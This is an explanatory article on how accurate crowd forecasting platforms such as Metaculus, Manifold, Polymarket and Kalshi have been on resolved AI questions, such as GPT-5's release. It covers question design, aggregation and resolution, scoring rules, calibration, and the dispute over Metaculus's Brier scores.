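# How accurate crowd forecasting platforms have been on AI questions that have resolved

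## How a question about AI becomes a scored forecast

Crowd forecasting platforms are websites that combine many people's estimates of how likely a future event is into one published probability. Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi do this for questions about artificial intelligence, such as whether a model will reach a given score on a test, when a company will release its next system, and what the company will then say about it. Many of these are now *resolved questions*, meaning that someone authorized to do so has declared the outcome, and anyone can compare the crowd's forecast with it.

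How much we can learn from the comparison depends on choices people make well before there is anything to score. Someone has to choose the question's wording and the source used to determine the answer. The platform has its own method for combining hundreds of forecasts into one number. Whoever computes the score must decide which moment or period to take that number from.

### Stated probabilities and market prices

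Metaculus asks its users for probabilities directly. Someone who thinks an event is 30% likely moves a slider to 30%, and the site combines everyone's answers. Metaculus does not consider itself a prediction market because users don't buy or sell anything, though some tournaments carry cash prizes. Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* reports 22,000 questions and more than 3.2 million predictions on the platform over 12 years, across all subjects.

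Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi are prediction markets, where traders buy and sell shares that pay a fixed sum if an event happens and nothing if it does not, so people read the price as a probability. Manifold gives the example of a share that costs 50 cents and pays $1. A trader who thinks the event is 60% likely expects to gain 10 cents per share and buys, which pushes the price up towards 60 cents. A trader who thinks the price is too high has the same incentive to sell, which pushes it back down.

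Manifold users bet mana, a play currency that they can't convert into cash. New users receive 1,000 mana for free, and anyone can open a market on any subject. Polymarket and Kalshi users bet real money. Kalshi's *How are prices determined?* uses the example of a company that may launch a product by the end of the year. If traders put the chance at 70%, a Yes contract costs 70 cents and a No contract costs 30 cents, and the two buyers together supply the dollar at stake.

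However, the price Polymarket displays is the midpoint between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell, so a market with a buyer at 34 cents and a seller at 40 cents appears as 37%, although nobody is offering to trade at that price. If the gap is wider than ten cents, the site displays the price of the last trade instead, which may be old in a quiet market.

### Writing the question

GPT-5, the language model that OpenAI announced on 7 August 2025, is a useful example because forecasters had been asking about it for years and in several forms. A user named H559 wrote Metaculus' *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023), which opened on 15 March 2023 and drew 1,229 forecasters. Any logged-in Metaculus user may propose a question, but moderators choose which ones to publish and edit them for clarity. Manifold users can publish questions without a moderator's approval.

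The most important part of a question is its resolution criteria, which define the outcomes that count. Polymarket warns traders that a market's title only describes the question and that the market resolves according to its rules. Even a small difference between the two can matter. The title of Manifold's *GPT-5 launches before July 31, 2025?* (2025) excludes July 31, but its criteria include it. OpenAI missed the deadline by a week, so the answer was No on either reading.

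"Release" needs a more careful definition than "announce". The creator of Manifold's *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model expected to be called GPT-5?* counted only a broad official release, either free or at a reasonable price. The creator ruled out an anonymous trial on a public testing site, like the one OpenAI ran before GPT-4o, and a limited preview through Microsoft's cloud service, like the one GPT-4 received. If OpenAI chose another name, it would have to make clear that this was the model everyone had been waiting for. The creator also kept the right to revise these terms to fit the spirit of the question. Metaculus is warier of revision because changing a question's meaning can penalise people who have already forecast, and its administrators prefer to clarify a question soon after it opens.

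Criteria should also name a source, which for company events is often the company itself. The creator of Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?* (2025) relied on OpenAI's press releases, blog posts and executives' statements, and counted silence as No. Here, AGI (artificial general intelligence) meant a system at or above human level across a wide range of tasks. The market resolved No on 8 August, a day after OpenAI announced GPT-5.

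### Formats and subjects

A yes-or-no question with a deadline is the simplest format. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025) opened that February and resolved Yes, with its 393 forecasters giving a final probability of 99.9%.

When a question asks for a date, forecasters on Metaculus spread their probability over a range of possible days, and the site reports the median and the quartiles, between which half of the probability lies. H559's question closed with a median of 14 August 2025 and quartiles of 30 July and 12 September. The crowd put 2.4% on dates after 15 May 2026, the end of the range. Another user, lbiii (2024), opened a separate question on when GPT-5 would become available to the general public. GPT-5 was announced and became available on the same day, so the two questions have the same answer, but they opened on different dates and drew separate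 forecasts.

| Question about GPT-5 | Platform | Crowd's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will OpenAI announce it? | Metaculus | 14 August 2025 (median) | 7 August 2025 |
| When will the public have access? | Metaculus, by lbiii | 12 August 2025 (median) | 7 August 2025 |
| Will OpenAI announce it in 2025? | Metaculus | 99.9% at the end | Yes |
| Will it launch by 31 July 2025? | Manifold | 19% at one point before closing | No |

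Questions about a number work the same way as questions about a date, and in AI the number is often a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with known answers used to test and compare AI models. The benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, for example, has 2,500 expert-level questions from dozens of subjects. In *What will be the best score by an AI...* (2025), Metaculus asked forecasters to predict the top score on the whole exam by the end of 2025. The median of the first 14 forecasters was 64.6%, with quartiles of about 51% and 75%.

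Manifold users can forecast whether the same number will pass each of several thresholds. In Manifold's *Humanity's Last Exam score in 2025?* (2025), traders at one point gave a 93% chance of a score above 25%, a 55% chance of one above 50% and an 18% chance of one above 75%. The site derived an expected score of 53.8% from these forecasts. The market's creator named the source as the leaderboard of Scale AI, a company that publishes results on the exam, "or other credible sources", which leaves room for argument if two sources report different scores. OpenAI's o1 was among the leading models when the market began, with a score of 8.81%. OpenAI had introduced it in September 2024 and it was the first *reasoning model*, a language model trained to work through long intermediate steps before answering.

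Questions about benchmark scores, release dates and company events are common, but the AI category is broader. When Metaculus staff reviewed the platform's AI questions, they found some on laboratory funding, new laws, export bans, hardware, AI adoption and the popularity of research fields. A forecaster who is good at predicting legislation may not be especially good at predicting benchmark scores, and an average over the whole category combines accuracy on both.

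### From many forecasts to one

Metaculus publishes a Community Prediction, a median of its users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. Metaculus illustrates it with three imaginary forecasters. Alex says 80% and Bailey 60%, so the Community Prediction starts at 70%. On the second day Cedar joins with 20%, and the median falls to 60%, where a plain average would have fallen to 53%. Bailey withdraws after the third day, and the median drops another ten points to 50% without any news. A median resists a single extreme opinion when there are many forecasters, but some AI questions have crowds not much larger than the three in this example.

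Metaculus hides the Community Prediction for a while after a question opens, so that the first few forecasts do not anchor the rest. Each forecast stands until the forecaster changes or withdraws it. This is probably why, on 7 August, the crowd forecast on the GPT-5 question still put a quarter of its probability on dates before 30 July, even though those dates had passed without an announcement.

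Metaculus also computed another aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to forecasters with good records and pushed the result towards 0 or 1, on the theory that crowd forecasts are systematically underconfident. It was about as accurate as the Community Prediction on questions that resolved in 2021. Metaculus retired it in November 2024, but many published assessments of the platform's record use it.

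Market prices weight opinions by money. A confident trader with a large stake can influence the price more than a dozen cautious ones, and a single bet can move the price a long way in a market with little money. Manifold says this in its documentation and recommends placing more trust in markets with more capital.

### Closing and resolution

Once a question closes, it accepts no more forecasts or trades. Someone then establishes what happened so that the question can be resolved with an official outcome. Who does this varies by platform.

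Only administrators resolve questions on Metaculus. On Manifold, the creator of a market resolves it, using personal judgement where the criteria allow, and moderators step in only in exceptional cases. Creators can also resolve a yes-or-no market to a percentage in between, though Manifold discourages this unless there is a good reason. According to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*, the company determines each outcome itself from the rules and data source in the contract, usually within hours.

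On Polymarket, anyone may propose a question's outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and the proposal stands if nobody disputes it within two hours. A dispute requires an equal bond and leads to a new proposal. If somebody disputes that one too, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on the answer, and the whole process takes four to six days. Anyone who proposes a wrong or premature answer loses the bond.

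Platforms don't score questions that never get an answer, which they label "ambiguous", "annulled" or "N/A". For example, *If GPT-4 is created, when will it be announced?* (Matthew_Barnett, 2021) drew 37 forecasters with a median forecast of August 2022, and Metaculus resolved it as "Ambiguous" on 1 January 2023.

### What the score covers

Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over every instant between a question's opening and its scheduled closing, according to its *Scores FAQ*. If the question resolves early, the remaining time counts as zero. The zeros prevent a trick on questions that can resolve Yes at any time but No only at the end, such as whether a new person will walk on the Moon before 2030. Without them, a forecaster could gain points by forecasting a near-certain Yes early on, when the question could only resolve Yes, and lowering the probability later.

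For example, the crowd's median on the GPT-5 question was within a week of the right date by the end, but the Community Prediction earned a baseline score of only 7.0. On that scale, 0 means spreading probability evenly over the whole range, and 183 is the best possible score. The median score on such questions across Metaculus was 14 as of November 2023. The question resolved before its scheduled close in May 2026, so 280 of its 1,156 days counted as zero, but leaving those days out raises the score only to about 9. The crowd's forecast must therefore have been vague or wrong for much of the two years before it became precise.

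The crowd's peer score, which compares a forecast with those of other users, was 59.2. On the same question and over the same period, the crowd did far better than its typical member but only slightly better than a forecast that gave every outcome equal probability.

Another score, the "spot" score, uses the forecast at one fixed moment. For this question Metaculus set that moment at 16 March 2023, the day after opening and almost two and a half years before the announcement. The moment or period that a score uses is its *evaluation time*, and a late one makes almost any crowd look more accurate. For example, the 99.9% forecast that OpenAI would announce GPT-5 in 2025 may well reflect forecasts made after the announcement, because Metaculus didn't resolve that question until the following day.

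Forecasts on open questions also move a lot. The question on Humanity's Last Exam had a median of 64.6% with 14 forecasters. When Metaculus later listed it beside a question by elifland (2022) about answering questions on long texts, 24 people had forecast and the median had fallen to 49.3%. The Community Prediction's score on that question will depend on which of the two figures a scorer uses.

The choice of questions and of aggregate can change the measured accuracy as much as the timing can. Yes-or-no questions are usually scored with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where 0 is perfect and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. In an early analysis, one Metaculus aggregate, the Community Prediction, scored 0.237 on AI questions, which led to a claim that it was close to chance. Metaculus staff replied that the analysis covered only a small subset,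 and that the score over all 64 resolved yes-or-no AI questions was 0.207. Another aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, scored 0.182 on the same 64. On questions about numbers and dates, the simpler Community Prediction did slightly better.

Prieto (2023) examined a separate set of 111 questions on AI progress that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. The questions had horizons of six months to more than six years, and 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. The analysis mainly used Metaculus' proprietary aggregate rather than the plain median.

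Comparing platforms is harder still, because they do not carry the same questions. Some generate dozens of markets a day on whether a quantity will fall within a certain range, while others have fewer questions, with longer horizons and more uncertain answers. For this reason wasabipesto, whose project *Calibration City* tracks the accuracy of all four platforms, was reluctant to publish an overall Brier score for any of them. The project later matched 931 markets with essentially equivalent criteria and graded them against each other. Kalshi was ahead by a few percent overall, but the ranking varied by subject.

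## What the scores measure and what they hide

The Metaculus crowd's Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no AI questions reflects both how well people forecast and how predictable the questions were. The number would also be different under another scoring rule, or if the forecasts were scored at a different time while each question was open. Whether 0.207 is "near chance" is disputed, and the answer depends on the scoring formulas.

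### Scoring a yes-or-no question

The obvious way to score forecasters, by the probability they gave to whatever happened, encourages them to exaggerate. Metaculus illustrates this with a fair die. The chance of rolling a six is about 17%, but a forecaster who says so scores 0.72 on average, while one who says 5% scores 0.80.

Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* if forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they believe. It is *strictly* proper if no other forecast does as well (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). Counting how often a forecaster was on the right side of 50% is proper but not strictly so, because 51% and 99% get the same credit.

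The Brier score and the log score are both strictly proper. Write p for the probability of Yes, and o for the outcome, which is 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Then:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the answer is Yes and 0.49 if it is No, and the score for a set of questions is the average of their individual scores. Someone who picks probabilities at random averages 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

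The log score uses only P, the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that happened:

Log score = ln(P)

A perfect forecast has a log score of 0 and every other forecast scores below 0, so higher is better, while lower is better for the Brier score. The two scores differ most when forecasts are close to 0% or 100%. A wrong forecast of 99% has a log score of −4.6 and a wrong forecast of 99.9% has −6.9, but the Brier score only rises from 0.980 to 0.998. Metaculus chose the log score because of this difference, as it wants good forecasts of unlikely events with large consequences.

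Users don't see the raw log score. They see a *baseline score*, which Metaculus rescales so that 50% earns 0 and certainty in the right answer earns 100:

Baseline score = 100 × (log₂(P) + 1)

A forecast of 80% earns 68 points if it is right and loses 132 if it is wrong. The median on resolved yes-or-no questions was +17 as of November 2023, about what a forecaster would earn by always giving the correct answer a 56% probability.

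Suppose a forecaster says 99.9% on ten questions and is right on nine. Their average Brier score is 0.10, which looks very good, but their average baseline score is 0.2, about the same as saying 50% every time. A second forecaster who says 65% on the same ten questions has a worse Brier score, 0.15, but a much better baseline score, 29. Both scoring rules are strictly proper, yet they rank the two forecasters differently. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* makes the general point that strictly proper rules need not rank imperfect forecasters in the same order.

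The peer score is also built from log scores:

Peer score = 100 × (ln(P) − the average of ln(P) among the other forecasters)

In the earlier example, Alex, Bailey and Cedar forecast 80%, 60% and 20%. If the event happens, their peer scores are +83.7, +40.5 and −124.2, which sum to zero, as peer scores on a question always do. The crowd's median of 60%, scored against all three, gets +27. If the event doesn't happen, the median gets 0. Metaculus explains that a median usually beats the average log score of the people it comes from, so the Community Prediction's peer score is positive on most questions. This helps to explain why the crowd's peer score on the GPT-5 question was so much higher than its baseline score.

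### Scoring a number or a date

When a question asks for a benchmark score or a release date, the forecast is a curve over the possible answers. It helps to rescale the question's range to run from 0 to 1, so that a flat forecast, which treats every answer in the range as equally likely, has a height of 1. The log score then depends on the height of the forecaster's curve at the answer that turned out to be right:

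Baseline score = 100 × (ln(height at the outcome) − ln(height of a flat forecast)) ÷ 2

If answers can also fall outside the range, Metaculus lowers the flat forecast to 0.95 or 0.9, which leaves 5% for each open end. Dividing the score by 2 brings the average roughly into line with yes-or-no questions. The site also adds 0.01 to the height of every curve so that nobody can score minus infinity. The crowd scored 7.0 on the GPT-5 announcement date, which is what a forecaster would get for a curve that was always 15% higher than the flat one at the right date.

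The other common score, CRPS, breaks the question into many yes-or-no questions. For any threshold x, a forecast implies a probability F(x) that the answer will be x or lower. That probability has a Brier score, and CRPS is the average over all thresholds:

CRPS = ∫₀¹ (F(x) − 1[outcome ≤ x])² dx

The term in square brackets equals 1 if the outcome is x or lower and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, as with the Brier score. An uninformed forecast always gets a Brier score of 0.25, but its CRPS depends on the outcome. A flat forecast scores 0.083 if the answer lands in the middle of the range and 0.333 if it lands at either end. On the AI questions that Metaculus staff analysed, flat forecasts averaged 0.172, so the crowd had to score below that to do better. If a question's author doubles the range and the forecaster's curve stays where it was, the same miss gets half the CRPS.

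Unlike the log score, CRPS rewards forecasts for putting probability close to the outcome. For example, two people might forecast the top score on a benchmark, from 0% to 100%, where the answer turns out to be 62%. One spreads all their probability evenly between 50% and 60%, and the other spreads it evenly over the whole range. The first has the better CRPS, 0.053 against 0.098 (lower is better). On Metaculus' baseline score, which is a log score, the first gets −230, the worst possible, and the second gets 0.

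The argument for the log score is that the forecaster who missed by two points had almost ruled out what happened, though many people would side with that forecaster. CRPS can also give strange results, because it favours outcomes near the middle of a forecast however little probability the forecaster put there. For example, a forecaster might expect a company to release a model either early or late in the year, and split their probability evenly between 10–30% and 70–90% of the way through. A release exactly halfway through, which they thought impossible, gets a CRPS of 0.133. A release 20% of the way through, in the centre of one of their windows, gets a worse score of 0.158.

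*Scoring Rules* illustrates a weakness of the log score with two forecasts of the goals in a soccer match. Both give the same probability to the actual result, so they get the same log score, even though one also puts considerable probability on results far from it. When Metaculus surveyed its users, they were fairly evenly split between the two kinds of score, and the site kept the log score.

The choice of scoring rule affects how Metaculus' own two aggregates compare on AI questions about numbers and dates. They were roughly level on CRPS, but the Community Prediction was clearly ahead on the log score. Metaculus staff attributed this to a few questions on which the crowd was overconfident and the Metaculus Prediction was even more overconfident because it pushed the forecast further. One reader of their analysis at first concluded the opposite, thinking that a higher log score was worse.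 This mistake is easy to make because statisticians don't agree on whether higher scores are better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that Gneiting and Raftery treat higher scores as better, while most recent papers treat lower scores as better.

### Splitting the Brier score

An average Brier score can be split exactly into three terms if we group the questions by the forecast they received:

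Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Suppose a crowd forecasts 100 questions. It gives 60 of them a 10% chance, and 12 of those (20%) resolve yes. It gives the other 40 a 90% chance, and 28 of those (70%) resolve yes. The base rate is 40%.

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the crowd's forecast for each group and how often that group's events happened. The gap is 10 percentage points in the first group and 20 in the second, so the error is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.2² = 0.022. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the base rate, and it measures how well the crowd separated likely events from unlikely ones. Here it is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.060. Uncertainty is the base rate times its complement, 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.240, and the crowd's forecasts don't affect it. The Brier score is 0.022 − 0.060 + 0.240 = 0.202.

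Two crowds can reach the same total in very different ways. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, computed the terms for trades on Kalshi up to the end of 2025 in six subjects, none of them AI:

| Subject | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.119 | 0.024 | 0.147 |
| Finance | 0.156 | 0.000 | 0.083 |
| Entertainment | 0.160 | 0.001 | 0.087 |
| Weather | 0.172 | 0.000 | 0.057 |
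| Crypto | 0.174 | 0.000 | 0.073 |
| Sports | 0.185 | 0.000 | 0.063 |

Of the six categories, political markets had the best Brier score but by far the worst calibration. Their prices predicted which events would happen very well but were poor estimates of the exact probabilities. Sports markets had the worst Brier score even though their prices were almost perfectly calibrated.

Poor calibration can also give a forecast a bad score even when it distinguishes likely events from unlikely ones. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) compared daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger. A leading European weather model distinguished wet days from dry ones better than a reference forecast based on past climate, with a discrimination score of 0.044 against 0.032. But its calibration error was three times as large, and its Brier score of 0.266 was worse than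 the 0.244 that comes from forecasting the base rate every day.

Even perfect calibration doesn't guarantee a low score. If an event has a true chance p and the forecaster predicts exactly p, the expected Brier score is p × (1 − p). This is 0.09 when the chance is 10% or 90%, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, and 0.25 at 50%. Metaculus staff used this argument to defend the score of 0.207, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster would do worse than that on average on questions with chances between about 30% and 70%.

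The argument assumes that a question such as whether a company will release a model by June has a "true chance". A commenter objected that with enough information even a coin flip is predictable, so the real probability is always 0 or 1. A staff member agreed that the term was somewhat silly but kept it as the simplest available. I think the objection matters more for AI than for coins, since an employee of the company may know the release date. A score near 0.25 could mean either that nobody could have known the answer or that the crowd lacked information somebody could have had.

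### What counts as no skill

Always saying 50% is a poor stand-in for ignorance, because most questions resolve no. If 36.5% of the questions in a set resolve yes, someone who says 36.5% every time scores 0.365 × 0.635 = 0.232 without knowing anything about any particular question. The *skill score* measures improvement on this forecaster:

Skill score = 1 − (Brier score ÷ Brier score of always predicting the base rate)

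A crowd that scores 0.21 on such a set is 16% better than a forecaster who always says 50%, but its skill score is only 0.09.

Base rates vary a lot between question sets. In Le's data, 41.3% of Kalshi's sports markets resolved yes, compared with only 24.0% of its weather markets, where always saying 24% would give a Brier score of 0.182. Base rates affect scores more when a question has many possible answers. If a market asks which of ten companies will top a ranking, and an analyst scores it as ten yes-or-no questions, a forecaster who knows nothing about the companies can say 10% for each and get a Brier score of 0.09. The same forecasts would get an average baseline score of +53 on Metaculus' yes-or-no scale, three times the site's median.

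An uninformed but sensible forecaster would have guessed a figure much closer to the base rate than to 50%, even though nobody knows the base rate until the questions have resolved. In 2023 they couldn't have known that exactly 36.5% of a set would resolve yes, but they could have looked at earlier questions and seen that fewer than half did.

For questions about numbers and dates, the usual baseline is a flat forecast, which spreads probability evenly across the range set by the question's writer. The choice of range affects how hard the baseline is to beat. If everyone expects a model to be released within two years and the range covers ten, almost any forecast will beat a flat one. A harder test is to compare the crowd with a simple extension of the past trend.

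### When to take the forecast

Suppose a question is open for 100 days and resolves yes. The crowd's forecast is 20% for the first 60 days, 70% for the next 30 and 95% for the last 10.

| Evaluation time | Brier score | Metaculus baseline score |
|---|---|---|
| At close | 0.0025 | +93 |
| Midpoint (day 50) | 0.64 | −132 |
| Average over 100 days | 0.41 | −55 |

The crowd looks almost perfect when scored at close but much worse than a coin flip when scored at the midpoint. The time-averaged score is 0.6 × 0.64 + 0.3 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.0025, or about 0.41, and nearly all of it comes from the first 60 days.

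The score at close measures only whether the crowd had seen the event coming by the last day. The midpoint score is a better test of foresight but depends on a single day. The time average is the score a reader could expect from the forecast on a random day. Metaculus uses time averages to encourage forecasters to keep updating, but it concedes that people with good judgement and little time score poorly as a result. It has considered instead ranking forecasters by the forecast they have in place 10% of the way through the time a question is open.

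Analysts can also score the forecast from a set time before a question resolved, say 30 days, but then the scoring date depends on the outcome. If a question asks whether something will happen by December and it happens in March, the scored forecast comes from February, a date nobody could have picked in advance. If it never happens, the forecast comes from late in the year, when the answer was probably already clear. Metaculus avoids this problem by counting zeros for the time after an early resolution, but these pull both good and bad scores toward zero. If the question in the table had been due to run for 200 days, its score would have been −28 instead of −55. Adding zeros doesn't work with the Brier score, where zero means a perfect forecast.

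### Reading a calibration plot

A calibration plot shows the forecast probability along the bottom and the share of events that happened up the side. Perfectly calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. In the example with 100 questions, the point for 10% forecasts sits at 20%, above the line, and the point for 90% forecasts sits at 70%, below it. This crowd is overconfident, because its forecasts are too close to 0% and 100%. An underconfident crowd's points fall below the line on the left and above it on the right. If every point is above the line, the crowd's forecasts were too low at every level of probability.

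A point on the diagonal of a calibration plot doesn't by itself show that a forecaster can tell one question from another, because a forecaster who always states the base rate has a single point exactly on the line. With few questions, a well-calibrated forecaster's point can also fall far from the diagonal by chance. If a perfectly calibrated crowd gives 70% to each of ten independent events, there is a 92% chance that between five and nine of them will happen, so the point could easily land at 50% or 90%.

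Error bars on a calibration plot show how much room there is for luck, but interpreting them requires knowing their type and level. *Confidence bands* surround the observed frequencies and show where the true frequencies may lie. *Consistency bands* surround the diagonal and show where a perfectly calibrated forecaster's points would probably fall. The plot that Metaculus staff published for AI questions used 50% intervals, and about half of them touched the diagonal. This is roughly what we'd expect from good calibration, because a 50% interval should miss the true value half the time.

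Most calibration plots sort forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and the choice of bins can change the plot's shape. Dimitriadis and colleagues got drastically different plots from the same 86 rain forecasts when they used nine, ten and eleven bins. Removing the bins doesn't help when every forecast is a different number. Each question is then its own group, with a frequency of 0% or 100%, and the calibration error equals the whole Brier score, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out.

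Dimitriadis and colleagues derive the groups from the data instead. They sort the forecasts and assume only that questions with higher forecasts resolve yes at least as often. Wherever the frequency drops from one forecast to the next, they merge the two and average their frequencies, repeating this until no drops remain. For example, if forecasts of 10%, 30%, 40% and 80% resolve no, yes, no and yes, the middle two merge into a group with a frequency of 50%. This removes the arbitrary choice of bins, but it can't make up for a lack of questions. With only the four in this example, the method implies that the 80% forecast should have been 100%.

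Some studies reduce the calibration plot to a single slope. A slope of 1 is ideal, a higher one means prices are too close to 50%, and a lower one means they are too extreme. In Le's Kalshi data, the average slope was 0.99 in the last hour before a market closed and 1.32 more than a month before, so calibration too depends on when prices are evaluated. It also varies by subject. When the price was 75 cents, the event happened about 89% of the time in politics and 69% in weather. A plot that pooled the two could make these prices look well calibrated, even though they were too low in politics and too high in weather.

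Error bars are also usually calculated as if the questions were independent. When Le allowed for related trades on the same event, the standard errors were around 50 times as large as they were with every trade treated as independent.

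## Metaculus's record on AI questions

Published Brier scores for the Metaculus crowd on AI questions range from 0.146 to 0.237. The scores cover different sets of questions and use forecasts from different moments, so the difference between them doesn't show that the crowd got better or worse. All of the questions resolved before June 2023, more than a year before the first reasoning model.

### The tournament of 2018–2019

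The earliest score comes from a tournament that Metaculus ran between December 2018 and December 2019 with the AI Index, a Stanford project that collects data on the field. The organisers used structured interviews to find and write 100 questions they expected policymakers to value, and forecasters made 2,700 predictions on them. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) reports an average Brier score of 0.146 for the crowd on the questions that had resolved by then. A forecaster who always gave the correct answer a 62% chance would score about the same.

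Many of the 100 questions were still open at that point. Mishra and colleagues don't say how many had resolved or when Metaculus took each forecast, so the score is hard to interpret. Only questions that resolved within 21 months of the tournament's start could count, and short-term questions tend to be easier. A question about whether something would happen by 2025 could count that early only if the event had already happened. Metaculus itself reported the figure, in a talk by its employee Ben Goldhaber at a Stanford workshop.

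### AI compared with other subjects

Metaculus publishes its accuracy on a track-record page. On 13 March 2023, the page showed a Brier score for the Community Prediction of 0.237 on questions in the "Artificial intelligence" category and 0.126 on all questions (lower is better). These scores use the "all times" setting, which averages over the whole period a question was open. The default setting used the forecast at resolution and gave scores of 0.198 and 0.092. On both settings, the score on AI questions was about twice as high as the overall score.

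Base rates don't explain the difference. About 34% of all yes-or-no questions on the site had resolved yes, compared with 36.5% in the AI category. Forecasting those percentages on every question would have scored 0.224 overall and 0.232 on AI. Relative to those scores, the crowd's skill score was about 0.44 on all questions and −0.02 on AI, where it did slightly worse than the base rate. A separate calculation with forecasts from evenly spaced dates gives the crowd a score of 0.230 on AI, slightly better than the base rate, so the two were about equally accurate on AI questions.

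Metaculus staff suspected that AI questions are harder to predict, which may be part of the explanation. However, the Metaculus Prediction, which used the same users' forecasts, scored 0.168 in the same AI category. Reweighting the forecasts shouldn't have helped so much if nobody could have predicted these events. Apparently, either some users had useful information that the plain median diluted, or the median was too cautious. Luck may also explain some of the large advantage on a few dozen AI questions, since the two aggregates scored almost the same on all questions, at 0.120 and 0.126.

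The page had a third, better score for AI, 0.146, which happens to match the tournament's. It was for what Metaculus calls *postdictions*, the forecasts its latest algorithm would have made if the algorithm and its calibration data had existed when each question closed. Nobody could have read these forecasts at the time, so they are weak evidence of how far a reader should have trusted the site.

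Across 1,374 resolved yes-or-no questions on all subjects, those with more forecasters had slightly lower (better) Brier scores, with a correlation of −0.08. Among the 33 AI questions in the same data, the correlation was +0.07, which is far too weak to distinguish from zero. Of 17 such comparisons for the AI questions, on features such as a question's age and how much its forecast had moved, only one was significant at the 5% level, about what we would expect by chance. A sample of 33 questions is unlikely to show which kinds of AI questions the crowd forecasts well.

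### Accuracy further from the outcome

The track-record page could also score forecasts from a set time before each question resolved. In spring 2023 it gave these Brier scores, with the number of questions in brackets:

| Time before resolution | AI: Community Prediction | AI: Metaculus Prediction | All subjects: Community Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 0.198 (46) | 0.128 (46) | 0.092 (1,710) |
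| 1 month | 0.205 (40) | 0.142 (40) | 0.112 (1,463) |
| 6 months | 0.240 (21) | 0.119 (21) | 0.127 (777) |
| 1 year | 0.254 (13) | 0.107 (13) | 0.145 (334) |
| 3 years | 0.292 (1) | 0.007 (1) | 0.133 (57) |

Six months before resolution, the Community Prediction on AI questions was barely better than always forecasting 50%, and a year before it was slightly worse. Across all subjects, the Community Prediction was also less accurate further from resolution, but its Brier score stayed well below 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%, up to three years out. At five years its score was 0.278, based on only eight questions.

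However, the scores in the AI rows depend heavily on individual questions. The three-year row covers only one question, on which the Community Prediction was 54 percentage points from the outcome and the Metaculus Prediction about 8. The one-year row covers 13 questions, so a single confident mistake, such as a 90% forecast on a question that resolved no, would add 0.06 to the average.

The rows also contain different questions, because only questions that were open at least a year before they resolved can have a one-year forecast. Of the 46 AI questions at resolution, 33 are missing from the one-year row. This probably explains why the Metaculus Prediction seems more accurate a year before resolution (0.107) than at resolution (0.128). Questions that stay open longer resolve yes less often, so an aggregate that pushes doubtful forecasts towards 0 will do well on them.

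The same pattern makes the Community Prediction's 0.254 look worse. If only two of the 13 questions resolved yes, someone who gave all 13 a 15% chance would have scored 0.13, about half the crowd's score, without knowing anything about AI. The actual number of yes resolutions isn't available, but if long questions rarely resolve yes, a score of 0.25 is easy to beat.

### Metaculus' reply

The score of 0.237 led to the claim that the crowd's AI forecasts were close to random. On 30 May 2023, Metaculus (2023) published a reply by three of its staff, Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred. They pooled four overlapping categories and series of AI questions. This gave them 64 resolved yes-or-no questions, with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users, and 88 resolved questions about numbers or dates, with 13,683 forecasts from 1,114 users. They averaged each score over the time from a question's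 first forecast to its close.

| Type of question | Number | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction | Uninformed forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no (Brier score) | 64 | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.25 |
| Number or date (CRPS) | 88 | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.172 |

On yes-or-no questions, the Community Prediction was 17% better than the uninformed forecast and the Metaculus Prediction was 27% better. On questions about numbers and dates, they were 44% and 40% better, respectively. Metaculus concluded that both aggregates "robustly outperform naïve baselines" and that the crowd did better on numbers and dates than on yes-or-no questions.

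The evidence is strongest for questions about numbers and dates. Metaculus staff used a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly resamples the original questions, with repeats allowed, to estimate how much the average score varies. The crowd's CRPS was as bad as 0.172 in fewer than one in a thousand samples, so the result is unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of questions, at least if the questions were independent.

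But the uninformed forecast here spreads probability evenly across the question's range, which makes it easy to beat if the range is wide. The bootstrap supports only the modest claim that the crowd knew something about these questions. It doesn't test whether the crowd knew more than a reader with a chart of past results.

A reader asked for the data and code so that others could reproduce the analysis, citing the "obvious conflict of interest" in a platform grading itself. A staff member replied that the data were available through the site's API. The code was mixed in with a larger project, but he offered to share it.

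The reply's scores also differ from those on Metaculus' own track-record page, and the difference is unexplained. On 10 April, seven weeks before the reply, the page had 64 resolved yes-or-no questions in its AI categories, the same number as the reply. Its all-times score for the Community Prediction was 0.210, close to the reply's 0.207, but its score for the Metaculus Prediction was 0.160, compared with 0.182 in the reply. The lists of categories weren't identical, and the two calculations may have weighted forecasts differently over time. The Metaculus Prediction beat the Community Prediction in both, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

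### Was the crowd "near chance"?

Metaculus gave two main reasons for rejecting the claim. The first was that the 0.237 figure came from "only a small subset" of its AI questions. This is an odd description, because the narrower category had 46 of the 64 resolved yes-or-no questions in the wider set, or more than 70%.

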